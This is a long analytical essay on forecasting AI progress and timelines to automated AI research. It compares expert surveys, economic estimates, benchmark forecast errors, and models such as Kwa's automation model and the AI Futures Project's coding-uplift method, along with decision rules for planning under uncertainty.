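### Surveys of AI researchers

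*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* came closer to asking about a break. It asked some participants how likely it was that this argument is about right: once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress much faster within five years. This probability is conditional on AI already doing the research. To get a weight on a break by 2035, for example, a forecaster would have to multiply it by the chance that AI takes over research early enough.

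The same survey asked for dates, and the answers depended heavily on the question. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would outperform humans at every task, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. Slow deployment could explain some of that 69-year gap, but probably not all of it, since employers would have a strong reason to adopt machines that do every job better.

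Respondents didn't supply whole distributions either, only three year-probability pairs for each milestone. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst then has to fit a continuous distribution to each answer and combine the results, and that both steps involve judgement. A researcher might expect one likely period, or two, an early one if there is a break and a late one if there isn't. Three points are too few to distinguish these cases, so the analyst's choice of curve determines whether the fitted distribution has one peak or two.

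### Economic forecasts without a break

Official economic forecasts mostly extend recent growth. Karger and colleagues compare their results with nine other forecasts of US growth for 2025 to 2029, and eight of these lie between 1.9% and 2.1% a year. The ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, to rise by 0.8% a year in the late 2020s and 1.1% in the late 2040s. The 2025 figure was about 1%, so the CBO's baseline contains no lasting acceleration.

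Academic estimates of AI's effect often exclude a break through their assumptions about what AI can do. Karger and colleagues summarise several:

| Estimate | Effect on productivity growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | 0.07 percentage points a year | Most tasks now exposed to AI are low-value or not yet reliably automatable |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year | AI does the tasks that GPT-4 could do with supporting software |
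| Anton Korinek | Growth could exceed 18% a year | AGI already exists |

Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel assume that AI's abilities stay close to what they were when they wrote. Aghion and Bunel add that the gains will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas, which is the feedback that takeoff models represent. Korinek assumes that AGI has arrived. These estimates conflict much less than they appear to, because each depends on a different assumption. Combining them into one forecast would require a probability for each assumption.

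The economists in the survey gave such probabilities, but these made little difference to their growth forecasts. Their median forecast for 2045 to 2049 is 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 100% would therefore add only about one percentage point to an economist's forecast. The economists expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity and computers, and an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips to limit growth. AI experts' median forecast under rapid progress is 5.3%. Karger and colleagues find that disagreement about long-run growth comes mainly from beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

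Risk forecasts depend much more on the weight given to rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance if progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid, of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Leaving out the moderate scenario, a 14% weight on rapid progress and 86% on slow progress gives an overall risk of 0.21%, two thirds of which comes from the rapid scenario. The weight hardly matters for life satisfaction, since the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports nearly the same forecasts for it however fast AI advances.

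### RAND's review

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that trends in computing power, investment and scaling laws have predictive value. But they warn that annual assessments could be too slow if major capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and call for monitoring that can "detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends".

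They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, as one would expect if priors strongly influence their conclusions. The field has no set of resolved AGI forecasts that could show whose priors are better calibrated.

RAND advises planners to spend less effort on precise probabilities and to plan for scenarios that are plausible and consequential, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they consider one unlikely. It also advises them to agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider. One suggested trigger is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives a related figure from Anthropic, which reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's internal research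 and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

Scenario planning reduces the need for an exact weight but doesn't remove it. A government with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend preparing for each scenario, and a 1% chance of an explosion in AI progress would justify a different level of spending from a 30% chance.

### One year of forecasts

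The best-documented test of forecasters' judgement is a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents came through social media or a newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so the group was unusually open to fast progress.

The last column of the table shows the actual progress divided by the progress the median respondent predicted. For the four percentage scores, progress is the change in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a steady rise in ability produces a steady rise in log-odds.

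| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ predicted progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The median respondent was about right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. OpenAI's o3 model had raised some of the starting scores before many people answered. Measuring from the new scores lowers the SWE-Bench ratio to 0.5 and barely changes the FrontierMath ratio.

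Respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue had grown about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had extrapolated growth of two- to threefold. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

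Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than other respondents did, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. A year of results did not help settle whether short or long timelines were more reasonable.

### Forecasts between two trends

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year. The longest 50% time horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress looked faster than the trend, but Cotra wasn't sure it was, and forecast a median of 24 hours with an 80th percentile of about 40. After METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the January forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by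 December.

The 24-hour median was too low, since GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours by November. The trend since 2023 can explain the miss without a new break. METR estimates a doubling every 131 days over that period, which leads from five hours in late November 2025 to about 42 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra had placed the median between the old trend and this newer one, which continued. The revised guess of 100 hours looks too high so far, although METR has changed its tasks and may not have measured the strongest models.

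Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, gives a similar explanation for a larger set of forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scores 18 months of predictions and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the outcomes most. AI experts were closer but still too low, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and Todd admits to giving too little weight to further acceleration.

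Todd made five formal forecasts in 2025, of which three are within the stated intervals and two were far too low. One of the two was for FrontierMath, where Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and AI reached 94% by September. Todd attributes part of this error to misjudging what steady progress looks like on a percentage scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

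Whether that 94% was a break from the trend depends on whether o3 counts as part of the trend. If log-odds had kept rising at their average 2025 pace, measured from the 2% score before o3, FrontierMath would have reached about 91% by the end of September 2026, which makes 94% almost unsurprising. Measuring from the 24% score after o3 treats o3 as a one-off jump and gives 55%, which makes 94% a large surprise.

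Todd also calculates, from the AI Futures Project's own review, that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. This supports its account of 2025 and 2026, but is much weaker support for the weight it gives to superexponential growth, because most of the scenario's acceleration comes later.

### What a missed forecast can reveal

Progress can exceed a forecast because a break occurred, because the trend was already steeper than the forecaster thought, or because the forecaster believed in the steeper trend but gave a lower number. The size of a single error doesn't distinguish these cases, but errors at several dates can help. The next table shows how many times longer the actual time horizon is than an invented forecaster predicted.

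| Cause of the error | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump of one doubling, then the predicted trend | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Predicted doubling every 7 months, actual every 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| Believed 3.5 months, but forecast a pace halfway to the 7-month trend | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

A forecast that misses a jump is off by a constant amount, while the error in a forecast with the wrong slope keeps growing. After six months the two errors are nearly the same size, and many surveys ask about only one date, so the two are often hard to tell apart. Shading a forecast produces the same pattern of errors as a smaller mistake about the slope, so only the forecaster's written reasoning can distinguish them. Cotra and Todd both wrote down their reasoning, and it suggests that they shaded their forecasts.

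Epoch AI dates the acceleration to 2024, before any of these forecasts were made. Much of the forecasters' error since then therefore came from not recognising a break that had already happened. This is a reason for them to adopt a new slope sooner, but it doesn't show that they gave too little weight to the chance of another break.

A forecaster can also be right about the trend in AI's ability but wrong about what a milestone requires. In late 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant annual chance of about 6%. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. AI solved one in September 2026, while Epoch AI's index for mathematics showed no matching acceleration. Todd had expected a wider gap between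 solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries, which was a mistake about what the problems require more than about the speed of progress.

### Few independent tests

The earlier record is less one-sided. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks, and an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* went through 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall.

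Recent misses also overlap. The same few AI models set the records in mathematics, programming and computer use, and better models raise revenue too. If *n* errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they say as much about forecasters' average bias as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent errors would. Five errors with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. The same caution applies when RAND treats the shared move of surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models towards earlier AGI dates as a stronger signal.

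Overlap matters even more for a rare event. Suppose one forecaster gives a break a 10% chance each year and another gives it 2%. Over 18 months, the chances are 14.6% and 3.0%, so a confirmed break would favour the first forecaster by a factor of 4.9. If that break raised scores on five benchmarks, someone who counted each as a separate break would multiply five factors of 4.9 together and get about 2,800.

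If no break occurred in those 18 months, an undecided observer would move only from 50% to 47% on the higher rate.

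## Ways to make a forecast depend less on the prior

Forecasters will probably disagree for years about how much prior weight to give discontinuity hypotheses, because evidence about discontinuities accumulates slowly. Some have therefore tried to build forecasts that depend less on that prior.

### Leaving out the disputed parameter

Kwa's model without *d*, which he published in a METR research note in February 2026, has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. Instead of time horizons, it forecasts *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

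S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − b)

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

The upper line is the equation for software efficiency *S* that most takeoff models use. Research effort comes from human staff *L* and computing power *C*. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the staff available for each remaining task. In the lower line, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly that share rises from there.

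Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

If we use the middle of each range, AI needs about two million times as much effective compute to reach 99% automation. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 5.7 years, ending in September 2031. The simulations give a median in 2032, because software gains get harder to find and the inputs grow more slowly after 2029.

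The model is useful mainly to people who reject superexponential growth. They can't dismiss a date in the early 2030s by setting *d* to 1, because Kwa gets a date in that range without superexponential growth. Most of the simulations also show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

However, the model still depends on judgement about a parameter that nobody has measured well. The same rough calculation gives early 2029 if *v* is at the fast end of Kwa's range and spring 2034 if it is at the slow end. In Kwa's sensitivity test, the median moves into 2036 if going from 50% to 73% takes more than a 37-fold gain. He drew every parameter from a triangular distribution, which gives zero probability to anything outside its range.

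The shape of the curve for *f* is also an assumption. In the model, once AI does most of the work, each tenfold gain in effective compute removes roughly the same fraction of what is left. If the last tasks are much harder than the others, automation will slow near the end, much as time horizons would with a *d* above 1. Kwa wanted to test the model on earlier years but thought this probably wasn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

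Kwa also leaves out the case in which progress "hits a wall". In his description, growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, no new architectures appear, and companies have nothing new to spend resources on usefully. If a forecaster gives this case a probability *w* and thinks that AI would then never reach 99% automation, their overall median is the date by which the model's probability of 99% automation reaches 0.5/(1 − *w*). For a 20% chance of a wall, that is the 62.5th percentile of the model's distribution.

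### Forecasting from coding uplift

The AI Futures Project kept *d* but looked for measures that make it less important. Its time horizon forecasts had also depended on the horizon an Automated Coder needs, which is hard to judge. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut that requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change and a faster doubling time helped move his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

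In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the project extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The calculation is

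5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months

which leads to May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 18 |
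| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 25 |

The last two rows show the main advantage of uplift. Switching from a subexponential curve to a superexponential one moves the date by seven months. In the April 2025 model, the same switch moved the date of reaching a 10-year time horizon by almost 11 years, because that target was 16 doublings away. The target here is just over four doublings away, so the effect of the curvature compounds over fewer doublings.

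The full AI Futures Model brings back some acceleration because its doubling time for uplift shortens as AI takes over the remaining coding tasks. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, the model's website gave a median of October 2027 for the uplift method, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

Another reader questioned whether uplift measures the right thing. An AI could make programmers 20 times faster and still be useless without them, whereas an Automated Coder has to work without human engineers. The project replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift shows how close AI is to doing all of it. That is reasonable as long as the last human contributions, such as planning a system, aren't unusually hard to automate. Kwa's curve depends on the same assumption.

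### Measuring uplift

Unlike time horizon, uplift has no standard test. Kokotajlo's doubling time draws on surveys of Anthropic employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. The project argues that exaggeration by employees wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration grew. This is true if they exaggerate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor. If they instead exaggerate uplift itself by 20% each time, the true figures are 1.04 and 3.3, and the doubling time falls from about two months to 1.2 months.

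Forecasters can use records of finished work, rather than self-reports, to estimate how much time AI saves. Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long the contributions to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

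Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026) calculates what this implies for a researcher's total output, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, in the simplest economic model.

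Estimates of total uplift normally depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work. If we knew only that AI made coding eight times as fast per hour, total uplift would be 2.2 if σ is 0.5 and 4.5 if σ is 2. Knowing that the amount of code rose eightfold narrows the range to between 2.75 and 2.91. Researchers spend more time coding when extra code is more valuable, so the amount they produce already reflects σ.

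Here, a better choice of measure makes a disputed parameter almost irrelevant, though this is partly luck, since the effect of σ nearly cancels only when output has risen by about e², or 7.4 times. Kwa's estimate also has other weaknesses, because AI may write longer code for the same function and researchers may produce code that is fun to make but adds little. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for this by a factor of 1.83 and allows for AI helping more with low-stakes code, which gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His overall estimate is about 2.5.

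Forecasters also have to distinguish between kinds of uplift. In Kwa's simplest case, AI makes coding 8 times as fast and researchers 2.8 times as productive, but overall research progress only 1.8 times as fast, because progress also needs computing power. Only the coding figure belongs in Kokotajlo's formula. Used as the current uplift, the coding figure would give 7 months, the productivity figure 17 and the overall progress figure 23.

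### Three methods from the same people

For its revenue method, the project observes that the leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extends that trend to the revenue it expects when an Automated Coder arrives. If the true figure is ten times higher, the forecast date is only a year later at the recent growth rate, or about 15 months later if revenue grows sixfold a year. But revenue can rise because more customers adopt AI, or fall because competitors cut prices, without any change in AI's abilities.

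The three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so he was struck that the methods agreed "independently", and he became somewhat more confident. According to a footnote from the project, its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs.

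Not looking at the results removes one source of agreement between the methods but leaves several others. Someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 will tend to find a shorter doubling time and a lower revenue target plausible. All three methods also estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs and then use the same model of how quickly effective compute will grow, so an error in that model would shift all three dates together.

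Suppose each method has a standard error of two years. Averaging three independent estimates would reduce this to 1.2 years, but averaging estimates with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it only to 1.9. Kokotajlo also cites a fourth check, that events have moved about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. He helped write that scenario, so this check isn't fully independent either, although the events are evidence. The project could test independence better by having different people set the inputs for each method without seeing one another's choices.

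Forecasters still disagree even when their methods agree. After the April 2026 update, Lifland's median was still two years later than Kokotajlo's, though both used the same model and data. A third forecaster at the project, Brendan, thought in August that the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He would get roughly the same result from epsilon-contamination by giving a 20% weight to an alternative with a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035.

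### Reporting where the conclusion flips

A forecaster can also leave the weight open and publish the result for every value of it. For a conclusion such as "arrival by 2030 is more likely than not", readers then need only one more number, the weight at which it stops being true. If *c* is the probability the conclusion requires, the mixture formula gives

w* = (c − F₀) / (F₁ − F₀)

where F₀ is the probability without the break and F₁ the probability with it. Someone who gives the break 10% doesn't have to argue with someone who gives it 30% if the conclusion flips at 60%.

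The original AI 2027 forecast can be treated this way, at least roughly. In Lifland's version of the time horizon method, Lifland and Jurkovic gave superexponential growth a 45% probability, and the overall chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was about 55%. If every superexponential run had reached a superhuman coder by then, those runs would account for 45 of the 55 percentage points. The other 10 points would have to come from the remaining 55% of runs, so at least 18% of those runs reached one in time. With F₀ at 18% and F₁ at 100%, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is more likely than not only if the weight on superexponential growth is above 39%. If fewer of the superexponential runs reached one in time, that threshold is lower.

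The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* puts the overall chance at about 30% after all corrections. Partway through the corrections, only 25% of the runs accelerated from the start. If the later corrections left this share unchanged, the same reasoning gives an F₀ of at least 7% and a flip at a weight of at least 46%.

| Conclusion about the end of 2027 | Original model | Corrected model |
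|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | True for any weight above 39% | False for any weight below 46% |
| At least a 10% chance | True for any weight | True for any weight above 4% |

The middle column gives the weights for superexponential growth, and the last column gives those for growth that accelerates immediately. The more modest conclusion holds up much better. A reader with a 5% weight should have rejected the claim that a superhuman coder would probably arrive by the end of 2027, but could have accepted a one-in-ten chance. The project has always described 2027 as a plausible year, and its forecasters' overall medians were later.

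These limits are wide because the headline figures give only the combined probability. The charts in the May 2025 appendix give more information. The AI Futures Project's interactive website for its *AI Futures Model* (2025) lets readers change parameters such as *d*, but they have to search for the flip point themselves. A table of F₀ and F₁ for each year would let anyone calculate it.

A flip point is correct only if the rest of the model is right. Correcting the AI 2027 model raised the flip point even for readers who hadn't changed their minds about acceleration. If growth might start to accelerate at any of several horizons, the forecaster needs a table instead of a single number, with the chance of acceleration along one side and the horizon at which it starts along the other.

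### Choosing actions that work across the range

titotal advised people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that would go badly if they turned out to be wrong. The AI Futures Project agreed, but thought that such plans should also work if AGI arrives soon. Lifland added that "extreme uncertainty" doesn't say much by itself. Spreading the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years would justify very different plans from giving some weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies.

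Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive at first and pays off over a whole career. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, while one who avoids all expensive commitments is assuming that it may be close. Lifland would rather state a probability. If the chance of AGI during the degree is 10%, he thinks the student should probably go.

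A public agency might face a similar choice about preparing for a milestone that AI could reach by 2030. In the invented forecast from earlier, weights on a break from 5% to 50% give a 6% to 39% chance that AI reaches it by then. In this example, where the payoffs are also invented, reaching the milestone with no preparation causes damage worth 100. A small programme costs 8 and prevents part of the damage, and a large one costs 30 and prevents all of it. The agency could also wait a year, learn for certain whether AI will reach the milestone by 2030, and start the large programme only if it will. Starting late would leave 40 of the damage.

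| Action | Payoff, no arrival | Payoff, arrival | Expected, 6% chance | Expected, 22% chance | Expected, 39% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −100 | −6.0 | −22.0 | −39.0 |
| Small programme now | −8 | −53 | −10.7 | −17.9 | −25.6 |
| Large programme now | −30 | −30 | −30.0 | −30.0 | −30.0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | −70 | −4.2 | −15.4 | −27.3 |

An agency with a single prior picks the action with the best expected payoff. If it averages the weights on the break and gets 22%, it should wait. It should switch to the small programme when the weight reaches 41%, which corresponds to a 32% chance of arrival, and to the large one at 64%. An official with a weight of 5% would therefore want to wait, while one with a weight of 50% would want the small programme.

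A worst-case rule doesn't require them to agree on a weight. For each action, the agency finds the lowest expected payoff under any prior in the set, then picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest. Here that is the small programme, with a lowest expected payoff of −25.6. Because the result is determined by the most pessimistic prior, it depends heavily on which extreme priors the set includes. If someone persuades the agency to include an 80% weight on the break, the agency would choose the large programme instead.

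Another rule picks the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an action's payoff and the best payoff available under the same prior. The small programme's maximum regret is 6.5, which occurs if the weight is 5%. Waiting has a maximum regret of 1.7, so this rule favours waiting. The two rules give different results because the worst-case rule depends only on how bad the outcome is, while regret also counts money spent on precautions that were probably unnecessary. The agency still has to use judgement to choose a rule and a set of priors.

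The case for waiting also depends on what the agency will learn. Suppose a year of new data gives a Bayes factor of only 1.7 in favour of the break, which raises a 5% weight to 8% and a 50% weight to 63%. If the agency does not expect certainty later, it should do nothing below a weight of 17% and choose the small programme between 17% and 64%. Neither official would therefore change course, and the information is worth nothing to them. New data may not even narrow the forecast. When a reader asked whether the results of 2026 would reduce uncertainty about when an Automated Coder would arrive, the AI Futures Project replied that they should on average, but that uncertainty could grow if progress turned out slower than expected, because the remaining probability would spread over later years in which computing power and staff grow more slowly.

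### Observations that could separate the curves

Some predictions that sound like tests of acceleration would come true even without it. Redwood Research expected AI to reach a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Suppose the horizon on such tasks was one year in March. Doubling every seven months would take it to 2.7 years by the end of December, and doubling every 3.6 months would take it to nearly seven. A superexponential curve would also reach the predicted range, so a correct prediction would barely favour any of the three over the others.

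Anthropic could get more informative evidence now by asking its researchers how they spend their time. In Kwa's analysis, an eightfold rise in code implies that they now spend 17% of their time coding if σ is 0.5, 50% if it is 1, and 83% if it is 2. Even a rough survey could distinguish between these shares. A low σ would mean that other research work is becoming a bottleneck, which is a reason to expect weaker feedback from automated research.

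By August 2027, uplift should show whether Kokotajlo's pace has continued. It would rise from 2 to 6.3 if it doubled every five months, and to 3.3 if it doubled every ten. If the measurement had a 95% interval of a factor of two in each direction, a result of 6.3 would favour the faster pace by about 5 to 1. With an interval of a factor of 1.5, the ratio would be nearly 130 to 1. But METR has found randomised trials hard to run because developers don't want to work without AI. Uplift would also reveal little about curvature. It would double only a few times, which makes an uplift forecast less sensitive to *d* but also makes *d* hard to measure. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, uplift would reach 7.1 instead of 6.3, a difference too small to detect.

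Time horizons are better for that but take longer. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon in late November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The Bayes factors are for a single result that falls exactly on that curve. The last column uses an interval as wide as the one METR gave for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Date | Exponential | Accelerating | Bayes factor, interval of 2× either way | Bayes factor, wide interval |
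|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | 127 hours | 133 hours | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| November 2027 | 403 hours | 576 hours | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| May 2028 | 1,280 hours | 3,820 hours | 120 | 4.4 |
| November 2028 | 4,060 hours | 55,000 hours | over a million | 4,400 |

The largest factors are not credible, because by then an error in the tasks or the statistical model would be a more likely explanation than such a lucky measurement. But the timing is informative, since the curves hardly differ for a year and strong evidence arrives around May 2028, the month Kokotajlo's simple extrapolation gives for the Automated Coder. By then, METR would also need tasks that take people about two years, and by that November, tasks that take 27 years. Building longer tasks in 2027 would therefore help more than measuring more models on the current ones.

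A plateau like Kwa's wall would take longer still to detect, since it would not begin until around 2030.
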